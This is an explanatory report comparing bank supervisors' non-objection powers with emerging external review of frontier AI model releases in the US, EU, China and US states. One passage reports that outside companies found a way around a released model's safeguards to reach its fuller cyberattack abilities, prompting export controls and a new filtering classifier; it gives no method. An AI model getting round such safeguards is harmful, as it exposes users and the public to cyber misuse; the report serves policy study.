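# Bank Supervisory Non-Objection and External Sign-Off on Frontier AI Model Releases

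## What a bank supervisor's non-objection is

Bank supervisors are public officials who monitor individual banks to keep them from failing. A bank's managers make most decisions themselves, but for a few, such as how much to pay shareholders or whether to enter an unfamiliar line of business, the bank may have to wait for a statement that its supervisor does not object. The supervisor can block the decision by withholding this statement, which is called a non-objection.

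Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence would create a similar veto over frontier models, those at or near the highest capability of their time. An outside body would have to approve such a model before the developer could sell access to it or publish its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Banks have worked under such vetoes for years, and their experience is evidence about how one might work for AI.

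### Bank capital and why governments supervise banks

A bank funds its loans and other assets mostly with money it owes to depositors and lenders. The rest is capital, mostly shareholders' money, which takes the first losses. Suppose a bank has $100 of assets, $92 of deposits and debt, and $8 of capital. If borrowers fail to repay $7, the shareholders are left with $1 and the depositors lose nothing. If the bank had first paid a $2 dividend, it would have had $6 of capital, and the same loss would have made it insolvent. Share buybacks also reduce capital. Supervisors track the capital ratio, which is capital divided by assets, usually with riskier assets counting for more.

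Without oversight, a bank will tend to hold too little capital because its owners do not bear the full cost of its failure. *Bank Supervision* (Hirtle and Kovner, 2020) traces the economic case for oversight to that gap. A failing bank inflicts losses on the banks that lent to it, and its hurried asset sales drive down the price of similar assets. Deposit insurance adds to the problem, since insured depositors have little reason to ask what the bank does with their money. But deposit insurance is only part of the reason for supervision, because the United States had federal bank supervision before it introduced federal deposit insurance in 1933.

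Conti-Brown and Vanatta (2025) treat the state's own exposure as central to bank supervision. According to the summary of their article in Just Money's *Current Scholarship*, supervisors represent a government that has in effect guaranteed the financial system and manages that commitment through supervision.

### How supervision differs from written rules

Regulation is the set of published rules on who may own a bank, what the bank may do and how much capital it must have. Agencies publish draft rules for public comment, and the final rules apply to every bank of the type they cover. Supervision is the ongoing inspection of individual banks. Examiners read internal reports, question managers and directors, test transactions and grade the bank. If they find a fault, they can confidentially demand that the bank fix it, and a bank that ignores the demand risks a public order, a fine or a limit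 on its growth.

Hirtle and Kovner describe a model in which rules rest on "hard" information that anyone can verify, such as whether a capital ratio exceeds the minimum. Supervisors gather "soft" information, such as the quality of a bank's risk management, which takes effort to obtain and judgment to assess. They can fit the remedy to what they find, so they can deal with dangers that no rule-writer foresaw. The advantage of a rule is that it commits the government in advance, so banks know what will follow if they break it.

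Some critics object to supervisors exercising judgment in private. Tahyar (2019), a bank lawyer, told the US Senate that banking is the only supervised sector and that its supervision "happens behind closed doors". The first claim is too strong, since the US nuclear regulator also stations inspectors at power plants, but the second is fair. Randal Quarles, then the Federal Reserve's vice chairman for supervision, accepted much of the complaint. According to the account of his speech in the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Quarles' Conundrum of Bank Supervision*, he recognised a public interest in confidential, tailored and fast supervision, but found it in tension with the duties of a constitutional government.

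There is decent evidence that supervision as a whole makes banks safer. *Can I Speak to Your Supervisor?* (Hirtle and Kovner, Liberty Street Economics, 2024) revisits the research. Troubled banks attract more attention, so simply comparing banks that get more and less supervision is misleading. Researchers have therefore looked for differences in supervision that have nothing to do with risk, such as those caused by a bank's distance from the supervisor's office. Nearly all the studies find that closer supervision reduces risk-taking, mostly without hurting profits. Results on lending are mixed. These studies measure examinations, enforcement orders and general attention, so they provide only indirect evidence about vetoes.

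### The 2009 stress test and the 2011 capital plan rule

The best-known veto in American banking, the yearly review of capital plans, grew out of the financial crisis that began in 2007. *Common Stock Repurchases during the Financial Crisis* (Hirtle 2013) found that large US bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) declared dividends of $9 billion to $12 billion a quarter from 2005 to 2007. Dividends did not fall far below that range until early 2009, more than a year into the crisis. Buybacks dropped much sooner, from $12 billion in the first quarter of 2007 to about $2 billion a year later, so the banks were not simply ignoring the danger. But investors tend to read a dividend cut as a sign of lasting trouble, which gives each bank a reason not to cut first.

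Many banks also did not know well how much they could lose. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank and the supervisor of these holding companies, had required stress tests since 1998. A stress test estimates a bank's losses and remaining capital in a hypothetical severe recession. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, found in *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010) that many banks had tested single portfolios but never the whole firm. At one company, the finance and risk teams ran separate tests without talking to each other. Supervisors had noticed such weaknesses in examinations from 2006 to 2008 but had not pressed hard for banks to fix them. Supervisors from seven countries reported similar problems in October 2009, and the New York Fed's *Senior Supervisors Group Issues Report on Risk Management Practices* (2009) lists governance and incentives among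 the weaknesses that remained.

In February 2009 the Federal Reserve and the other federal bank supervisors began testing the 19 largest bank holding companies together. Bernanke (2009), in *Statement regarding the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, put the staff at more than 150 examiners, economists, accountants and other specialists. They questioned and adjusted the banks' own estimates. The Federal Reserve reported in May, in *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009), that the 19 firms could lose about $600 billion over two years in a deeper recession than forecasters expected, and that ten of them needed a combined $75 billion of additional capital.

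At the end of 2008, all 19 firms had more capital than the written minimums required, many by a wide margin, so all of them would have passed a compliance check. GAO reported that most of the 19, using the supervisors' own economic assumptions, had first concluded that they needed no new capital. The supervisors' review reversed that conclusion for many of them. Nine of the ten firms found to need capital then raised it privately, and the Treasury supplied it to the tenth, the car lender GMAC.

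Supervisors also broke with custom by publishing each bank's results, hoping to calm investors. Bernanke (2013), in *Stress Testing Banks*, called the exercise a critical turning point in the crisis. He gave stress testing and capital planning some of the credit for the rise in a core capital ratio at 18 large firms, from 5.6% at the end of 2008 to 11.3% at the end of 2012. The economy also recovered over those years, and international negotiators agreed on stricter capital standards, so the rise does not show how much the reviews achieved.

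The Federal Reserve made the exercise permanent, beginning the Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review (CCAR) in 2011. Late that year it adopted a rule, *Capital Plans* (2011), for holding companies with at least $50 billion of assets, about 34 at the time. Each had to file a yearly capital plan describing its capital needs and the dividends and buybacks it intended. The rule's stated aim was to end the pre-crisis habit of paying out capital "without due consideration" of a long downturn. The Federal Reserve could object if a bank's capital would fall too low under stress. It could also object if the bank's analysis was unreasonable or it had left serious supervisory problems unresolved, even if its capital was ample. According to the Federal Register (2019), this second, qualitative kind of objection was originally meant to give banks a strong incentive to fix the weak risk measurement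 that the crisis had exposed.

### From notification to formal approval

A non-objection is one of several ways to require a firm to answer to a supervisor before acting. The table lists four, from weakest to strongest. Three of the examples come from the 2011 rule, which used different powers for different payouts.

| Power | What the bank must do | What silence means | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
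| Notification | Tell the supervisor | The bank needs no answer | A European bank reports a minor change to a risk model |
| Notification with a waiting period | Tell the supervisor and wait a fixed time | Yes | A healthy US bank gives 15 days' notice of a payout slightly above its plan |
| Non-objection | File a plan and wait for a statement | No | A large US bank files its yearly capital plan |
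| Formal approval | Apply and wait for permission | No | A US bank asks to pay out far more than its plan allowed |

Approval and non-objection differ less than their names suggest. Under the 2011 rule, the Federal Reserve applied the same standards to a plan and to a request for approval, had to give the bank written reasons if it refused either, and let the bank ask for a hearing. They differ mainly in who is responsible for the decision. In an approval the supervisor grants permission, while in a non-objection it states only that it will not stop the plan, and the bank's directors remain responsible for it. When one commenter urged the Federal Reserve not to substitute its judgment for the directors', it replied that the directors and senior management kept the primary responsibility.

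Whether silence counts as permission matters more. A well-capitalised bank that was performing as projected could give 15 days' notice that it would pay out more than its plan had described, and go ahead unless the Federal Reserve objected. The excess could be no more than 1% of the bank's core ("tier 1") capital, or $1 billion for a bank with $100 billion of such capital. A bank that did not meet these conditions needed approval, which the Federal Reserve undertook to grant or refuse within 30 days of receiving a complete application.

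On the first route, a bank gains legal permission after a period of time unless the supervisor acts to stop it and gives grounds. On the second, the bank has no permission until someone grants it, so delay has the effect of a refusal and may leave the bank with no decision to appeal against. When the supervisor is short of staff or cannot make up its mind, the first route lets risky plans go ahead unread, while the second holds up sound ones.

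Even when a bank may proceed if its supervisor stays silent, it may have less freedom than it appears to. The Federal Reserve could bar a bank from using the 15-day route. A bank that proceeds without a reply will also face the same examiners again, and they can lower its ratings, so it may prefer to wait for an explicit non-objection that the law does not require.

The Federal Reserve changed these defaults while writing the rule. Under its June 2011 proposal, a bank whose plan had drawn an objection could still have given notice of a payout. The final rule barred such payouts until the bank obtained a non-objection, unless the Federal Reserve had specifically allowed them. The Federal Reserve also decided to require approval instead of notice for most payouts above plan, because it said it would need significant information to judge them. It added the 15-day route as a concession to banks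 that wanted flexibility to respond to markets.

### Four kinds of bank review

Non-objection is best documented in capital plan review. A non-objection covered four quarters of payouts, although the plan itself covered nine. It did not cover payouts larger than those in the plan, and a bank that issued less new stock than planned could lose the right to pay its planned dividends, as the Federal Reserve's *Process and Requirements after CCAR 2019* explains. The Federal Reserve has since mostly stopped using this form of veto. From 2019 it phased out objections on qualitative grounds. In March 2020, according to later notes on GAO's *Federal Reserve* (2016), it replaced objections over capital levels with the stress capital buffer, a standing requirement that it sets from stress test results.

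Changes to risk models are closest in form to the release of a new AI model. Large banks in the European Union and the United Kingdom may use their own statistical models to estimate how risky their loans are, and those estimates help set how much capital they must hold. A revised model can therefore cut a bank's required capital without any change in its loans. Banks need their supervisor's permission before making a material change, but they only have to notify the supervisor of smaller ones. The supervisor has to judge successive versions of a technical system that the bank built and understands better than the supervisor does.

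When a bank proposes a new activity, supervisors have little history to judge. In November 2021 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters and supervises US national banks, told these banks to obtain a written non-objection before offering certain cryptocurrency services. One was custody, the safekeeping of the digital keys that control a customer's coins. The OCC dropped the requirement in March 2025.

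Conditions in charters and penalty orders give an agency a veto over some of a single firm's decisions. An agency that licenses a new bank can require it to seek a non-objection before it departs significantly from its business plan. An agency can also impose such a condition when it punishes an existing bank. When the OCC fined Citibank $400 million in October 2020 over weak risk management and controls, it also required the bank to obtain a non-objection before any significant new acquisition. In both cases, the agency used the leverage it had when licensing or punishing the bank to secure a say in later decisions.

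### Two questions for the comparison

The fact that banks were stronger after 2009 is by itself weak evidence that these vetoes improved safety, because much else changed at the same time. Better evidence would show that a review found a fault the bank had missed or played down, that the bank fixed it because the supervisor could otherwise block its plans, and that the fix lasted after the pressure eased.

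Several features of banking made supervisors' vetoes possible. Supervisors could express part of their standard as a ratio. They had examiners who already knew the bank, legal access to its records, and control over a licence the bank needed. The government also stood to pay if a large bank failed. A reviewer of frontier models could have the same legal power to say no but few of these advantages.

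## Who can review or block a frontier model release today

Neither the United States nor the European Union has a published rule that makes developers wait for a non-objection before they release a frontier model. China comes closer, because its filing system works as an approval for AI services offered to the public. The European Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn once it is on the market, and some US states make developers publish safety information. The US federal government has no licensing law for AI, but in June 2026 it held back the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI for two to three weeks.

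### Voluntary testing in the United States

American officials first got early access to frontier models by asking developers for it. The Biden administration created the AI Safety Institute in 2023 to evaluate such models, according to Fortune's *Trump administration embraces AI oversight policies it once rejected* (2026). Its successor, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models under agreements with their developers. Google and Microsoft agreed in May 2026 to give the government access for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years.

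These agreements are weaker than even a notification requirement, because no law obliges a developer to tell CAISI anything. CAISI can warn the developer and other officials about what it finds, but it cannot refuse permission for a release. It also lacks a bank examiner's legal right to see information a firm would rather withhold.

Some officials wanted much stronger oversight. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, President Trump's chief economic adviser, said developers should release models only after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug", Fortune reported. The Food and Drug Administration must approve a new drug before its maker can sell it, so Hassett was describing the strongest form of external sign-off.

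### Executive Order 14409

The order Trump signed on 2 June 2026 fell far short of requiring the kind of approval that drugs need. He had pulled an earlier draft on 21 May, reportedly because he feared it would hinder American companies competing with Chinese ones. That draft would have asked developers to share models with the government for up to 90 days before release, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). The signed version cut the period to 30 days.

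The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* covers only a model's abilities in cyberattack and defence. It gave agencies 60 days to build a classified set of tests for these abilities. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early.

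The 30 days in the order come before release to the trusted partners, although press and legal accounts often describe them as a review before public release. Public release comes after the partner stage, for which the order sets no length, so a developer that used all 30 days would release to the public later than day 30.

A developer that takes part gives notice and may wait, which resembles notification with a waiting period. But participation is voluntary, and the government gains no power to object when the period ends. Section 3(c) rules out reading the order to authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

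The order's routine closing clauses leave every agency's existing legal authority intact, so the Commerce Department kept whatever power it had to restrict a model by other means. They also give outsiders no rights they could enforce in court, so a developer could not use the order to hold the government to 30 days.

A White House official said on 3 August that the voluntary framework had been complete by its deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Staff went over it with companies at a meeting the next day. Forlini named Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies present in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), but was unsure whether the text was final. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) dates the framework's completion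 to August.

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the framework would probably set rules for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property while the government has a model. The White House had still not published the framework in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covers.

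### The export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Ten days after signing the order, the administration used a much stronger power. Anthropic had released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement extended to foreigners inside the United States, because export law can treat sharing controlled technology with them as a "deemed export". It also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

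*Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from the office of Rep. Liccardo, identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the legal basis. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) links the episode to the Commerce Department's growing use of "is informed" letters, which tell a single company that a particular product now needs a licence. The department can act in a day with such a letter, without writing a rule for the whole industry. HSF Kramer found no earlier case of the government using export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model.

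The order restricted only foreign access, so American customers could legally have kept using both models. But the order took effect at once, with 90 minutes to comply according to HSF Kramer, and Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The company has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect citizenship data. A developer that could reliably sort its users by nationality might keep its domestic service running under a similar order, which would make export controls a less effective way to block a domestic release.

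The two sides disagreed about the danger. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. The administration also said Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised the problem, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

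Anthropic replied that the method had exposed no ability unique to Mythos. In its own tests, several weaker models found the same software flaws. In the one case where Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, every model Anthropic tested could do the same. If correct, this comparison is useful evidence, because blocking a model does little good when other models offer the same help. But it comes from the company with the most to lose, and the government has not published its own assessment.

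Lutnick eased the controls in two steps. On 26 June he allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of more than 100 US institutions, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported. He also allowed Anthropic to give its own foreign employees access, and he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed blocked until 30 June, when the department lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

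By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, an automated filter that blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models and safeguards, and staff to work alongside government testers.

For those 18 days Anthropic was under a formal approval regime, in which the lack of a response counted as a refusal. It had far fewer procedural protections than banks had in the review of their capital plans, which gave them written reasons and the chance of a hearing. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complains that Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had presented its evidence only verbally.

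Earlier testing had not protected the release either. According to Anthropic's statement, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch. None of those testers had the job of stating, on the government's behalf, that it did not object to the release. A non-objection would have given Anthropic an official decision to rely on, though a supervisor could still have reopened it on new evidence.

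Several people doubted that the controls were lawful. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) noted that Lutnick had stretched laws on transferring sensitive technology to cover the mere use of a model. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access, sued the government. Anthropic chose to negotiate, so its own dispute produced no ruling on whether the controls were lawful.

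### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

In the same month, the government slowed a release without any published legal order. OpenAI had been showing officials its next model family, GPT-5.6, for about a month. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the models to around 20 companies on 26 June, and that the government approved each company's participation. The Information quoted a memo in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

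OpenAI described the government's role more mildly in public. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) states that OpenAI limited the preview at the government's request and "shared" the partners' participation with officials. That wording suggests OpenAI only notified officials, whereas Altman's memo and the Axios report both suggest that officials approved each customer. Altman had little reason to exaggerate the government's role to his own staff.

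OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began, and said the government had given it a green light. Altman said the company had made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*). He welcomed government testing as long as it was understandable, fair and quick. In its June statement, OpenAI had objected to making this kind of access process the long-term default, arguing that it kept the best tools from users, including those who defend computer systems.

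The green light worked as a non-objection. OpenAI delayed the general release until officials indicated that they would not object, and it remained responsible for the product. In theory, it could have refused to wait. But Anthropic's models had gone offline two weeks earlier, and OpenAI had good reason to expect that the government could force GPT-5.6 offline too.

### Whether the American reviews amount to a licence

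Critics call the combination of voluntary review and export controls a de facto licence. Conner uses the phrase "de facto AI model licensing system" in his title, and HSF Kramer doubts how voluntary a review can be when export controls may follow. Their argument rests on export law, not on any power in Executive Order 14409. A developer may lawfully skip the review, but officials can then use that law against the model after launch, when a shutdown hurts customers and costs the most. A cautious developer, like a cautious bank, will therefore wait for a signal from officials even though no statute requires it to.

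The administration answers that the framework is voluntary and points to the clause against licensing. Benno Kass, a Commerce Department spokesman, also defended the administration's speed, telling Semafor that officials had worked "in just two weeks" to protect security and American leadership in AI.

The critics are right about June, when Anthropic needed an actual licence and OpenAI waited for what amounted to permission. It is less clear whether a lasting system has replaced these improvised ones. Forlini reported that Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before releasing it in July, but early access alone does not show that Google would have obeyed a refusal. Because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot check whether participating developers gain any protection from export controls.

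In October, Trump also created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) listed consumers, religious organisations and AI companies among the groups it would consult. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force first met on 16 October, has a term of 120 days and has told developers to report incidents. At that meeting it set up committees on reporting, critical infrastructure and enforcement, according to Yang (2026) in the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn. Clayton has promised recommendations but has not given a date. None of these accounts describes a power to block a release.

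### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers to meet certain duties before release, but the European Commission's strongest powers apply afterwards. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The Commission may therefore hear about a model during training, but the developer can release it without waiting for a reply.

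The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, completed in July 2025, describes these duties in more detail. Developers that sign it agree to write a safety report on each such model before putting it on the European market and to give the report to the Commission's AI Office. The report covers the risks they found, the measures they took and why they judge the remaining risk acceptable. Its content is similar to that of a bank's capital plan, but the model can go on sale without the AI Office accepting the report.

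Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, either through the developer's ordinary access channels or by obtaining the source code. If it finds serious grounds for concern, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. EU courts can review the fine.

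On the ladder, this is notification, as for a European bank's minor model changes, with a power to intervene later. It does not delay harmless releases, but the Commission may find a fault only after millions of people have used the model, or after the developer has published weights that cannot be recalled.

### China

China's procedure works as an approval, although the law calls it a filing. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt research and internal use as long as the public has no access. A provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, this requirement covers general chatbots.

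The provider applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and submits its assessment with supporting documents, including its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. The provincial office reviews the file and tests the service, then passes the case to the national office, which issues a filing number. Without that number, a provider cannot safely launch to the public.

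Officials published technical requirements in 2024 that make part of the standard measurable. A provider needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The second limit prevents a provider from passing with a model that refuses nearly everything. The risks mostly concern content, such as political material, discrimination and breaches of privacy, so passing is weak evidence that a model cannot help with a cyberattack or evade its developer's control.

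The Measures set no deadline for this review. Separate rules from 2022 give regulators 30 working days to process a complete algorithm filing, which is a different and simpler step. The wait for the first group of chatbots is hard to interpret because it began before the Measures took effect. Baidu presented its Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to the public on 31 August, 16 days after they did. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them in that year, so it can evidently handle hundreds of cases, though the total leaves out refused and abandoned applications. Companies that build a product on an already registered model can use a lighter local registration.

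### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

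Developers must report serious safety incidents to California within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, which most reviews tied to release would miss. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but no state official can stop a release because the report is unconvincing. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

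New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, follows the same pattern but allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident. The bill the legislature first passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed that ban. The new AI office will be part of the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's banks and insurers. Illinois likewise imposes disclosure duties without giving the state a veto over releases.

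### The reviews side by side

The American entries for Commerce and OpenAI show how long each case took in June and July 2026, because no rule sets a time limit.

| Reviewer | Legal power | Trigger | Time allowed | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | None; testing by agreement | Developer offers a model | No period set by law | Developer hears the findings and may release |
| US agencies under Executive Order 14409 | None; voluntary access | Cyber abilities above a classified threshold | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | No power to refuse |
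| US Commerce Department | Formal approval, by export licence | Letter to one company | No limit; 18 days for Anthropic | No access for foreign nationals without a licence; criminal and civil penalties |
| US officials dealing with OpenAI | None published; non-objection in practice | Government request | No limit; 13 days from preview to public release | Preview limited to about 20 companies |
| European Commission | Notification, with power to restrict or recall | Training above 10^25 operations | Notice within two weeks; no wait for a reply | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
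| Cyberspace Administration of China | Filing that works as formal approval | Public service able to shape opinion | No deadline in the Measures | No public launch without a filing number |
| California | Disclosure | Training above 10^26 operations | Report due by release; incidents within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | Disclosure | Large developer of frontier models | Incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

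## Choosing which releases and changes need sign-off

Banks that use their own models to measure risk keep changing them, whether to add a year of loan data or to replace the method altogether. Reviewing every change would take up most of supervisors' time, but if no changes needed permission, a bank could win approval for a cautious model and then loosen it. A reviewer of frontier AI models would face the same problem, because developers keep altering their models after release.

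### Three classes of change in EU banking

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014) sorts changes to banks' internal risk models partly by their effect on risk-weighted assets, the risk-adjusted total that determines how much capital a bank must hold.

A material change needs the supervisor's permission. For a less important one, the bank must give notice at least two months before it starts using the new version. It can report any other change afterwards, at least once a year.

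A change is material and needs permission if it cuts the whole group's risk-weighted assets for credit risk by 1.5%, or those of the portfolio that the model covers by 15%. A 5% cut in the portfolio's risk-weighted assets requires advance notice. The two tests for permission are equivalent when the portfolio makes up a tenth of the group's total, since 15% of a tenth is 1.5%. The group test is stricter for larger portfolios and the portfolio test for smaller ones, so a bank needs permission to drastically loosen a minor model even if the group total barely changes.

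Only reductions count towards these thresholds, so the changes that meet them are those that benefit the bank. These are the changes where it has most reason to make its own loans look safer than they are.

The Commission also assigned some kinds of change to a class regardless of their effect on capital. A new definition of default, for example, always needs permission.

Suppose a group has €200 billion of risk-weighted assets for credit risk, including €40 billion from mortgages that one model rates. Three changes to that model could each fall into a different class.

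| Change to the mortgage model | Fall in risk-weighted assets | Share of mortgage total | Share of group total | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank adjusts its estimate of what it recovers from repossessed homes | €3.2 billion | 8% | 1.6% | Permission |
| The bank gives savings more weight in a borrower's score, with little effect on the ranking of borrowers | €2.4 billion | 6% | 1.2% | Two months' notice |
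| The bank adds the latest year of data and keeps its method | €0.8 billion | 2% | 0.4% | Report afterwards |

The adjustment to recoveries is far below the 15% portfolio threshold, but it needs permission because mortgages are a fifth of this group's total. If it saved only €2.8 billion, or 1.4% of the group total, two months' notice would be enough.

The bank classifies each change itself. When in doubt it must choose the higher class, and it may not split one material change into several small ones. The two months' notice gives the supervisor time to check the bank's choice and insist that it apply for permission. But some boundaries depend on definitions that the bank writes. For example, a new set of scoring criteria is material if it reorders borrowers "in a significant manner", and the bank decides how to measure the reordering and how much of it is significant.

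EU rules for trading risk models use a simpler scheme. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission Delegated Regulation on RTS specifying the conditions for assessing the materiality* (2025), material changes need approval and all others need four weeks' notice.

### Why the EU is revising its list

After ten years of this system, EU officials decided that too many changes needed permission. The European Banking Authority's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards On amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026) would shorten the list of changes that count as material regardless of their effect. The authority, which drafts detailed banking rules for the EU, sent the text to the Commission on 30 March 2026. The draft takes effect only if the Commission adopts it.

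The authority found that the volume of applications had strained supervisors and delayed improvements to models, including fixes for known faults. Banks' requests had also come to determine what supervisors worked on, leaving less time for investigations that supervisors wanted to start themselves. If a body that reviews AI models has a small staff and defines "change" broadly, it could likewise spend its time on routine filings and leave a more worrying model unexamined.

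The draft keeps the 1.5% and 15% thresholds. It also still requires permission for fundamental changes to the definition of default, to a model's design and to the way a bank turns its data into estimates of loss. A bank would need permission to switch from a simple linear model to a neural network even if its required capital stayed the same, because the more complex model is harder to interpret and challenge.

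The European Banking Authority also considered using only quantitative thresholds. Using a sample of model investigations from 2022 to 2024, it estimated that about 70% of the changes that needed permission would no longer need it. Those changes had needed approval because of their type, as their immediate effect on capital was too small to trigger a threshold. The authority called so large a cut unwarranted. A redesigned model can produce a similar capital requirement today but a very different one at another stage of the business cycle.

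Lower thresholds would not have solved the problem, because they would have covered many changes that needed no follow-up. The 70% figure is rough. The sample overlaps with a programme of model repairs across the EU, and the authority expects future changes to be less fundamental.

The draft also requires a bank to give notice before it removes a test that it uses to validate its models or lowers a test's pass mark, but lets it report stricter checks afterwards. The same distinction would suit AI safeguards, since a developer that has found a hole in a filter should not have to wait two months to close it.

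A bank can also take on a new risk without changing its model, by using the model on borrowers unlike those in the data used to build it. Under the draft, the bank needs permission to do this unless it can show that its data represent the new borrowers. It also needs permission if the new loans would add 15% or more to the risk-weighted assets that the model already covers. An increase triggers review here because the model may work badly on unfamiliar loans.

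### How far a new bank may depart from its plan

American supervisors use a looser test for new banks. Under the OCC's *Significant Deviation Policy* (2003), every newly chartered national bank must give at least 60 days' notice before it departs significantly from its business plan, and wait for a written statement of no objection. The policy defines a significant deviation only as a "material variance" from the plan or operations, and gives examples such as starting to lend to borrowers with poor credit, replacing ordinary customers' deposits with money from brokers, and entering untested markets.

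The condition covers the years when a bank is most fragile. In *Application to Charter Erebor Bank, National Association* (2025), the OCC applied it for three years to a bank that planned to serve technology companies and very wealthy users of virtual currencies. The OCC counted a change to the bank's own risk limits as a deviation. The FDIC has imposed a similar three-year condition when approving a bank for federal deposit insurance.

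Even experienced examiners find the line hard to draw. The OCC's *Appeal of Composite and Management Ratings, Violations of Law* (2018) describes a bank that had introduced a deposit product with a higher interest rate, which examiners treated as a breach of the condition. The OCC's ombudsman, who hears banks' appeals, overruled them because the approved plan had discussed the product and set no specific rates.

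The bank also lost on its updated plan, which projected much more mortgage business and lending. It cited guidance that "deviations in financial performance alone" do not require a non-objection. The ombudsman replied that projections show what a bank intends, whereas its results also depend on events it cannot control. He agreed with the examiners that the planned growth needed a non-objection, and said the same of planned deposit growth, which they had not listed.

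The bank kept its deposit product because its plan was vague about interest rates. An AI developer would likewise gain freedom by describing a release in general terms. To catch later departures from the approved plan, a reviewer would need it to specify the users, the tools the model can operate and the safeguards in place.

### Which banks had to face review

A size threshold determines which firms face review. In January 2017, the Federal Reserve (2017) exempted many of the holding companies under its capital plan rule from the qualitative part of the review. The exemption covered firms with $50 billion to $250 billion of total assets and less than $75 billion of nonbank assets, unless regulators considered them important to the global financial system. The 2017 rule also lowered the amount firms could pay out above their plans without prior approval, from 1% of tier 1 capital to 0.25%.

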